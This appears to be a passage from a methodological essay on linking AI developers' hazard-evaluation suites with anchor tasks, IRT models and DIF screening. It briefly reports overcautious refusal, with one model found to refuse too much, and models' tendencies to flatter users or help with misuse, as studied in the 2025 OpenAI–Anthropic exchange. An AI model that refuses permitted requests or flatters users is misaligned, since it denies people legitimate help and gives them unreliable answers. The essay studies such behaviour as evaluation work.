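This version is called compensatory because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Take a network attack with a value of 1 for both cyber and autonomy and k = 0. A model with abilities of 2 in cyber and −2 in autonomy has a 50% chance of completing it, the same as a model with 0 in both. That is hard to believe if the model with low autonomy can't stay on task for more than ten minutes. A noncompensatory formula multiplies a separate probability for each ability, which gives the lopsided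 model 0.88 × 0.12, or about a 10% chance, and the balanced one 25%. The difference also matters for linking because, according to *Effect of Noncompensatory Multidimensionality on Separate and Concurrent Estimation* (2001), the amount of bias from fitting a one-ability statistical model to data with several abilities depends on which kind of multidimensionality is present.

#### What the anchors have to fix

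Even when there is only one ability to measure, two separate fits produce two different scales, and anchor tasks are needed to put them on a common scale. In *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods*, Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 shared questions. The questions' difficulties have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first fit, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the second. Since the questions are the same, the difference must come from the scales. Multiplying the second set of difficulties by 1.06 / 0.97 = 1.09 and adding 0.29 gives it the same mean and standard deviation as the first. The same conversion applies to every other difficulty and ability in the second fit.

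With four abilities, each one needs its own zero and unit. Suppose all the anchor tasks were about cyber. The comparer could raise the autonomy ability of every developer 1 model by one unit, make developer 1's own autonomy tasks harder by the same amount, and get the same predicted scores. The data could not show which version was right, and the choice would be settled only if the software had an unstated default that both developers' models were equally good at autonomy on average.

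The comparer must also fix the directions of the abilities. The formula uses only the weighted sum of the abilities, so the comparer could replace "cyber" and "autonomy" with their sum and their difference, adjust the values of a, and again change no prediction. Abilities from two developers' fits might then have the same names but mean different things. Anchor tasks that clearly belong to a single domain prevent this. Multidimensional IRT therefore needs anchors in every domain, just as separate links do, and it can't make up for a suite's lack of persuasion tasks.

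#### What it gains, and how much data it needs

Its advantage over simply averaging the domains is that it estimates how strongly the abilities are correlated and uses results in one domain to sharpen the estimates in the others only to that extent. Lim and Lee tested this in a simulation with three subtests of 5 to 30 questions each and correlations of 0.7 to 0.95 between the abilities. Fitting the subtests together gave more bias but less random error than fitting them separately. One method, which models a general ability and a specific one for each subtest, tended to do best when the test was multidimensional, the subtests were short or the sample was small.

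"Small" in that study meant 1,000 people. Cook and Eignor report that the SAT typically used 2,500 to 3,000 people per question to fit even a one-ability model with three numbers for each question. A developer with five AI models has far fewer test-takers. Running each one many times on each task measures those five more precisely, but it can't show whether the same tasks would be hard for a sixth. The borrowing also depends on a correlation that is close to worthless when estimated from five models.

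The method is more practical if the task difficulties come from a large public set of models. The four-ability version of Epoch's index shows this is possible with general benchmarks, though it needed extra assumptions to give a consistent answer. For linking two developers' hazard suites, separate mean links are easier to check and probably no less accurate.

### Reusable anchor sets for language models

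Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, apply the one-scale-per-domain idea to language models. Their system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, builds a separate anchor set for each of four categories of behaviour. For each category, they ran nine reference models 40 times on every candidate task and kept a task only if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. They then fitted a one-ability IRT model and fixed the task difficulties. A new model only has to attempt anchor tasks to get a place on each scale.

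To see how much the scales depended on the choice of reference models, they left out each of the nine in turn and refitted the difficulties:

| Category | Anchor tasks | Lowest rank correlation of difficulties | Largest change in the omitted model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 293 | 0.992 | 0.034 |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 299 | 0.978 | 0.030 |
| Following constrained instructions | 183 | 0.988 | 0.045 |
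| Resisting pressure to agree with the user | 416 | 0.988 | 0.082 |

The abilities are in logits, the unit of θ in the logistic formula. A change of 0.082 logits moves the chance of success on an evenly matched task by only about 2 percentage points, so the models' positions are very stable. The difficulties of individual tasks are less stable. They typically moved by about 0.1 logits, roughly three times what random noise would explain, which suggests that some tasks are harder for particular models than a single ability score would predict.

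Wang and colleagues then tested five models from families that weren't in the reference group. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and category, the new model fell outside the range of the reference models. For these cases, the system generates new tasks that the model passes about half the time, runs them on the reference models, and adds them to the scale without changing the difficulties of the existing tasks. In the six cases they completed, adding these tasks changed the estimate from the full anchor set by 0.01 to 0.38 logits.

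An extension like this would be valuable for hazard suites, because anchor tasks quickly become too easy for models. It may be harder to do, though, because the reference models have to pass the new tasks some of the time. Two of the models that Epoch AI compared scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, so they can't help calibrate anything harder. The search also picks tasks by difficulty, not content, so a growing cyber block could drift towards one subskill unless someone checked its mix of subskills.

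The results also show why a profile is useful. Falcon-H1R-7B, one of the five new models, was the best at refusing harmful requests, with an ability of 3.60, and the worst at avoiding needless refusals, with −2.20. Averaging the two would hide the obvious explanation that it refuses too much. The average would also be hard to interpret, because zero on each scale is the reference models' mean in that category. Wang and colleagues treat each category as a separate measurement problem and leave combining them to future work.

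## Checking a finished link for content bias

A linked score looks the same whether or not the anchor was representative, so a reviewer has to redo the link in several ways and see whether the score changes. The reviewer can start with the easiest checks, which need only the anchor results by domain. The most informative check needs new test runs.

The examples use the same two suites as before. Developer 1's models lead by 10 points in cyber, trail by 5 in autonomy and tie in biology and persuasion. The anchor block has 10 tasks from each domain, and the comparer has linked the totals without reweighting.

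### Leaving out one domain at a time

The reviewer removes the biology tasks from the anchor, recalculates the link, puts the tasks back, and repeats this for each of the other domains.

| Domain left out | Gap on the remaining anchor tasks | Developer 1's average on Y's scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 49.25% | |
| Biology | 1.67 | 49.67% | +0.42 |
| Cyber | −1.67 | 46.33% | −2.92 |
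| Autonomy | 3.33 | 51.33% | +2.08 |
| Persuasion | 1.67 | 49.67% | +0.42 |

The jumps for cyber and autonomy are a bad sign. If developer 2 requires extra safeguards at 50%, leaving out the autonomy tasks is enough to put developer 1's average model over the threshold.

Under mean linking, the change from leaving out domain d is

v_d / (1 − v_d) × (A − δ_d)

where A is the gap on the full anchor, v_d is the domain's share of it and δ_d is the domain gap. For cyber, this is (0.25 / 0.75) × (1.25 − 10) = −2.92. A jump therefore means that the domain's gap is far from the average gap. It doesn't prove that the link is biased, because a perfectly matched anchor would jump too, but it does mean that the anchor's mix matters.

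The check can easily miss a domain with a small share of the anchor. Suppose persuasion makes up 5% of the anchor and its gap is 20 points above the average. Leaving it out changes the link by only about 1 point, but if persuasion makes up 20% of the suite, its smaller share in the anchor causes about 3 points of bias. The reviewer should look at the domain gaps as well as the jumps. The check also can't show whether the cyber anchor tasks are typical of the suite's cyber tasks. Repeating it with subskills, such as exploit development, at least shows whether the choice of cyber tasks affects the link.

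Chance can produce jumps too. If the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, each change in the table has a standard error of 1.8 points, so even the cyber jump could be noise. With 40 tasks per domain, the standard error is 0.9 points, and the cyber jump is clearly distinguishable from noise.

### Linking under each suite's mix

Next, the reviewer reweights the anchor to each suite's content mix. This puts developer 1's average on Y's scale at 48% with Y's weights and 51.25% with X's. Only the first figure is right for a conversion to Y, but the difference shows how much the result depends on content. If a safety threshold falls between the two figures, or if they put different developers ahead, that is a reason not to publish a single number.

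Like the previous check, this one assumes the anchor's tasks are typical of their domains. The range also isn't a confidence interval. With 10 tasks per domain, the difference between the two figures has a standard error of 2.6 points, so two developers with identical gaps in every domain would typically show a range of about 2 points by chance. The comparer should publish a margin of error for each end of the range.

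### Testing population invariance

Dorans and Holland published the usual measure of population invariance (whether every group of test-takers gives the same conversion) in 2000. von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, collected studies that apply it to five testing programs. For a score x on suite X, the measure is

RMSD(x) = √(Σ p_j [e_j(x) − e(x)]²) / σ_Y

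where e_j(x) is the converted score when only group j supplies the data, e(x) is the converted score when all the groups do, p_j is the weight of group j, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of scores on Y. RMSD stands for root mean squared difference. Averaging the squared differences over all the scores before taking the root gives a single summary number, REMSD. Under mean linking the two are equal, because the conversions differ by the same amount at every score.

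Suppose the two groups are the two developers' models, with equal weights. The correct conversion to Y lowers developer 1's scores by 1 point and raises developer 2's by 2.25. The conversion for both groups combined raises scores by 0.625 points, so each group's own conversion differs from it by 1.625 points. If scores on Y have a standard deviation of 9.5 points, REMSD is 1.625 / 9.5 = 0.17.

The 1.625 is half the 3.25-point range from the previous check, as it always is for two equally weighted developers under mean linking. The measure adds information only when each group includes models from both developers. For example, the reviewer can estimate one link from both developers' flagship models and another from both developers' small models.

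The reviewer should choose groups of AI models that probably differ in their skills, such as models with and without heavy training on cyber tasks. In a commentary in von Davier and Liu's volume, Petersen describes a biology test that gave very different links for pupils tested in May and pupils tested in December. Most of the May group had just finished a biology course, while most of the December group had taken theirs two years earlier.

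A link can have a REMSD of zero and still be badly biased. Suppose the anchor contains only cyber tasks, on which developer 1's flagships and small models both lead developer 2's by 10 points. Developer 1's flagships average 57% on X and developer 2's average 56% on Y, so the flagship link adds −57 + 56 + 10 = 9 points. The small models average 41% on X and 40% on Y, so their link also adds 9 points. The two links agree, which makes REMSD zero, but the correct conversion subtracts 1 point, so developer 1's converted scores are 10 points too high on average.

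Dorans, Liu and Hammond found the same thing with real answers in a study in that volume. They linked two versions of an SAT verbal test that had the same questions in a different order, so they knew the correct link. They tried a verbal anchor and, deliberately, a mathematics anchor. REMSD between male and female test-takers never exceeded 0.03 with either anchor, but the mathematics anchor biased scores by 0.09 to 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 for the verbal anchor.

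REMSD has no firm cut-off. Testing programs often ignore differences smaller than half a reported score unit, which Brennan, another commentator in the volume, calls a convenient benchmark, not a rule. In his example of two science tests, REMSD was below that benchmark, but the average difference between the male and female conversions was above it. For hazard suites, it is more useful to leave the difference in points and compare it with how far a model's score is from the threshold.

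With only a few models, the measure is also very imprecise. Suppose the difference between a model's scores on the two suites varies around its developer's average with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five independent models per developer, the unstandardised measure has a random error of about 1.3 points, nearly as large as the true value of 1.6. Because the measure can't be negative, it would typically be about 1 point even if the two developers had no real difference.

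Models from one developer aren't independent either, because they share data and training methods. If their deviations have a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and the random error rises to 2.2 points. Running the same models at several settings hardly helps. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations made from 16 base models. Two configurations of one model differed in estimated safety by 0.044 on average, while different models with similar failure rates differed by 0.465. For judging invariance, that is a sample of about 16, not 61. (Zhang and colleagues did repeat their analysis with the 16 base models, and their main findings held.)

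### Running some models on both suites

The most direct check is to run a few models on both full suites and compare their actual scores on Y with their linked scores. This measures the mean M_Y1, which the anchor design has to estimate. The check therefore captures every source of error, including anchor tasks that don't represent their domain well, but it can't show which source is responsible.

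Suppose the anchor had copied X's mix, so that the link adds 2.25 points to each X score. Three of developer 1's models then take suite Y:

| Model | Score on X | Linked score | Actual score on Y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 47.25% | 43% | +4.25 |
| B | 49% | 51.25% | 49% | +2.25 |
| C | 53% | 55.25% | 52% | +3.25 |

The errors are all positive and average 3.25 points, which suggests bias. If they were large in both directions but averaged zero, the link would be right for the group but unreliable for individual models.

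The reviewer must test models from both developers. An anchor with X's mix gives the right conversion for developer 2's models, so a reviewer who tested only those would find no error on average.

Brennan judges the size of the errors by taking the root mean square of the differences between actual and linked scores. He compares this with √2 times the test's standard error of measurement, which is roughly the error from using one form of a test in place of another. When he linked a school science test to the science part of the ACT, the error was 3.4 points, above the benchmark of 2.8. A developer can get a benchmark for its own hazard suite by splitting the suite into two matched halves.

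Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this check much easier to arrange. Each developer can run the same models on its own suite and publish the scores, without sharing hazardous tasks or unreleased models. But open-weight models may have different strengths from the frontier models the link is about, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's uneven results against GPT-5.5 showed.

Suppose an open-weight model scores 45% in biology, 15% in cyber, 20% in autonomy and 55% in persuasion. It gets 29.75% on X and 31% on Y, a difference of 1.25 points, so the link that adds 2.25 points is 1 point too high for it. A reviewer who relied on this model would badly underestimate the 3.25-point error for developer 1's model. It would be better if each developer also supplied at least one of its own recent models, even if it has to be an already public one.

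### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies first relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) report results for the same six models: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

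This has the form the fourth check needs, because every model took both developers' tests. But there was no linked score to compare the results with, and the tests mostly measured what models tend to do, such as flattering users or helping with misuse, not how capable they are of causing harm. The numbers wouldn't support a link anyway. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute values of their main behavioural scores aren't meaningful, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Some of OpenAI's conversations came from people looking for weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them word for word on Claude.

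OpenAI mostly ran the Claude models with reasoning on, while Anthropic ran its main behavioural tests on them with reasoning off. This setting could also explain a difference between a Claude model's results on the two sets of tests.

Still, the exchange shows that competitors can arrange access and share results before publication. An exchange designed to check a link would use capability tasks, fix the settings in advance and publish scores by domain. The common tests that CAISI and AISI run can supply anchor tasks, but they can't replace the fourth check unless an institute also runs both developers' full suites.

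### How anchor screening can remove real differences

Testing programs routinely screen anchors for differential item functioning (DIF). A task shows DIF if test-takers from two groups have different chances of solving it despite having the same overall ability. Some causes are faults, such as a bad translation or a task that leaked into one developer's training data. But a real difference in skills can produce the same pattern. If developer 1's models are unusually good at cyber, they will do better on cyber tasks than developer 2's models with the same total score, and a DIF test that assumes one general ability will flag those tasks.

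Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain that telling DIF from a real group difference requires extra assumptions, and that the standard methods assume some tasks, the reference questions, are free of DIF. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) found that the choice of reference questions had a large influence on which questions its tests flagged. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that if some reference questions have DIF themselves, the tests raise more false alarms and miss more real cases.

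School tests have the same problem. In *Effects of Misbehaving Common Items on Aggregate Scores*, Michaelides (2006) lists differences in teaching emphasis among the reasons a shared question can be harder for one group than another. He notes that testing programs are likely to drop such questions from the anchor. But if one group has learned more geometry, that difference is part of what the link should measure.

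#### What a purification rule does to the running example

Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe a screening procedure for the Duolingo English Test in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. They calibrate the questions separately for each quarter, then link the quarters through shared questions. In a step called purification, they fit a provisional link, remove the worst-fitting 10% of anchor questions, and refit, for up to five rounds. They then use a robust linking method, which gives less influence to questions that are inconsistent with the rest. The resulting question difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data.

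The screening rule is applied separately to each of the test's two dimensions. Suppose a comparer instead applied it to a whole anchor block of 40 hazard tasks, using the gap on each task and ignoring random variation. The average gap is 1.25 points, and the cyber tasks, with gaps of 10, are furthest from it. The first two rounds remove eight cyber tasks. The third removes the last two and an autonomy task, and the remaining rounds remove six more autonomy tasks.

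| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | Persuasion | Gap on the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.25 |
| After five rounds | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 | −0.65 |

The remaining tasks are much more consistent with each other, so the block looks cleaner. The error in converting developer 1's scores to Y's scale shrinks by luck from 1.25 points to 0.65, but the error in converting developer 2's scores to X's scale nearly doubles, from 2 points to 3.9. Reweighting would have corrected both conversions, but it is now impossible because no cyber tasks are left.

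Robust linking can have the same effect without removing anything, because it makes the link behave more like a median. The median gap in the original block is zero, and it would still be zero if developer 1's cyber lead were 40 points.

#### What happened with multilingual safety tests

Zhang and colleagues needed anchors to compare how safely models respond in ten languages. Conventional purification left them with none, because almost every prompt functioned differently in at least one language. So they kept the 40 prompts with the lowest average DIF and allowed these anchors to differ slightly between languages. A stricter method would have forced them to be identical.

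In a test of this method on simulated data, where the shifted prompts were known, half the prompts had shifted. When some had shifted in each direction, only 4% of the anchors chosen were shifted prompts. When all the shifts were in the same direction, 60% were, which is worse than choosing at random. This kind of screen relies on most prompts being sound or on the errors cancelling out. Neither condition holds when the anchor block is mostly cyber tasks and one developer leads in cyber.

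The prompts with the most DIF were concentrated in certain categories, such as theft and weapons, so discarding them would have changed the content of the test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reports a similar pattern in knowledge tests. The study used the most stable quarter of the questions as anchors, and question difficulty was more consistent across languages in science than in other subjects. Choosing anchors for stability alone would therefore tend to favour science.

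Reading the flagged prompts was more informative than the statistics alone. Zhang and colleagues found six serious mistranslations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". They also had native speakers examine 30 prompts that had extreme DIF despite perfect translations, and 12 of these involved a cultural or conceptual difference. A mistranslated prompt should be removed, but one that correctly shows that models respond differently in another language may be doing what the test is meant to do.

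#### A content rule for screening

Any screening of hazard anchors should follow a content rule that the comparer writes down before seeing the results:

1. Compare each task only with others in the same domain, and in the same subskill if there are enough tasks. A cyber task that fits the other cyber tasks stays in, however unusual the cyber gap is.
2. Remove a task only if someone who reads it, or the records of the models' attempts, finds a specific fault. A high DIF statistic is a reason to look, not a reason to delete.
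3. Replace each removed task with one from the same domain and subskill, so that the quotas stay the same.
4. Publish the link both with and without the removed tasks.

Screening within domains can't reveal a fault that affects a whole domain equally. If all the cyber tasks had leaked into developer 1's training data, the tasks' results would still agree with each other. The best test is to write new cyber tasks of the same kind and see whether developer 1's lead remains.

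### What a published comparison should disclose

A reader needs enough information to repeat at least the first two checks. The comparison should therefore include:

- **The suites' content mixes**, with the date of each version and the rule for assigning tasks to domains.
- **The anchor's content mix**, before and after screening, with the number of tasks in each domain and the reason for every removal.
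- **The gap in each domain**, with its margin of error, the names of the models and the conditions of testing.
- **The range of linked scores** under each suite's weights, and under any other weights that the comparer considered.
- **The scores of any models that took both suites**, or a statement that none did.
- **The claims that the link doesn't support.** In the running example, a linked average of 48% doesn't show that developer 1's models have the same cyber skills as developer 2's, that any one of them has crossed a threshold on suite Y, or that the same conversion will hold for the next release.
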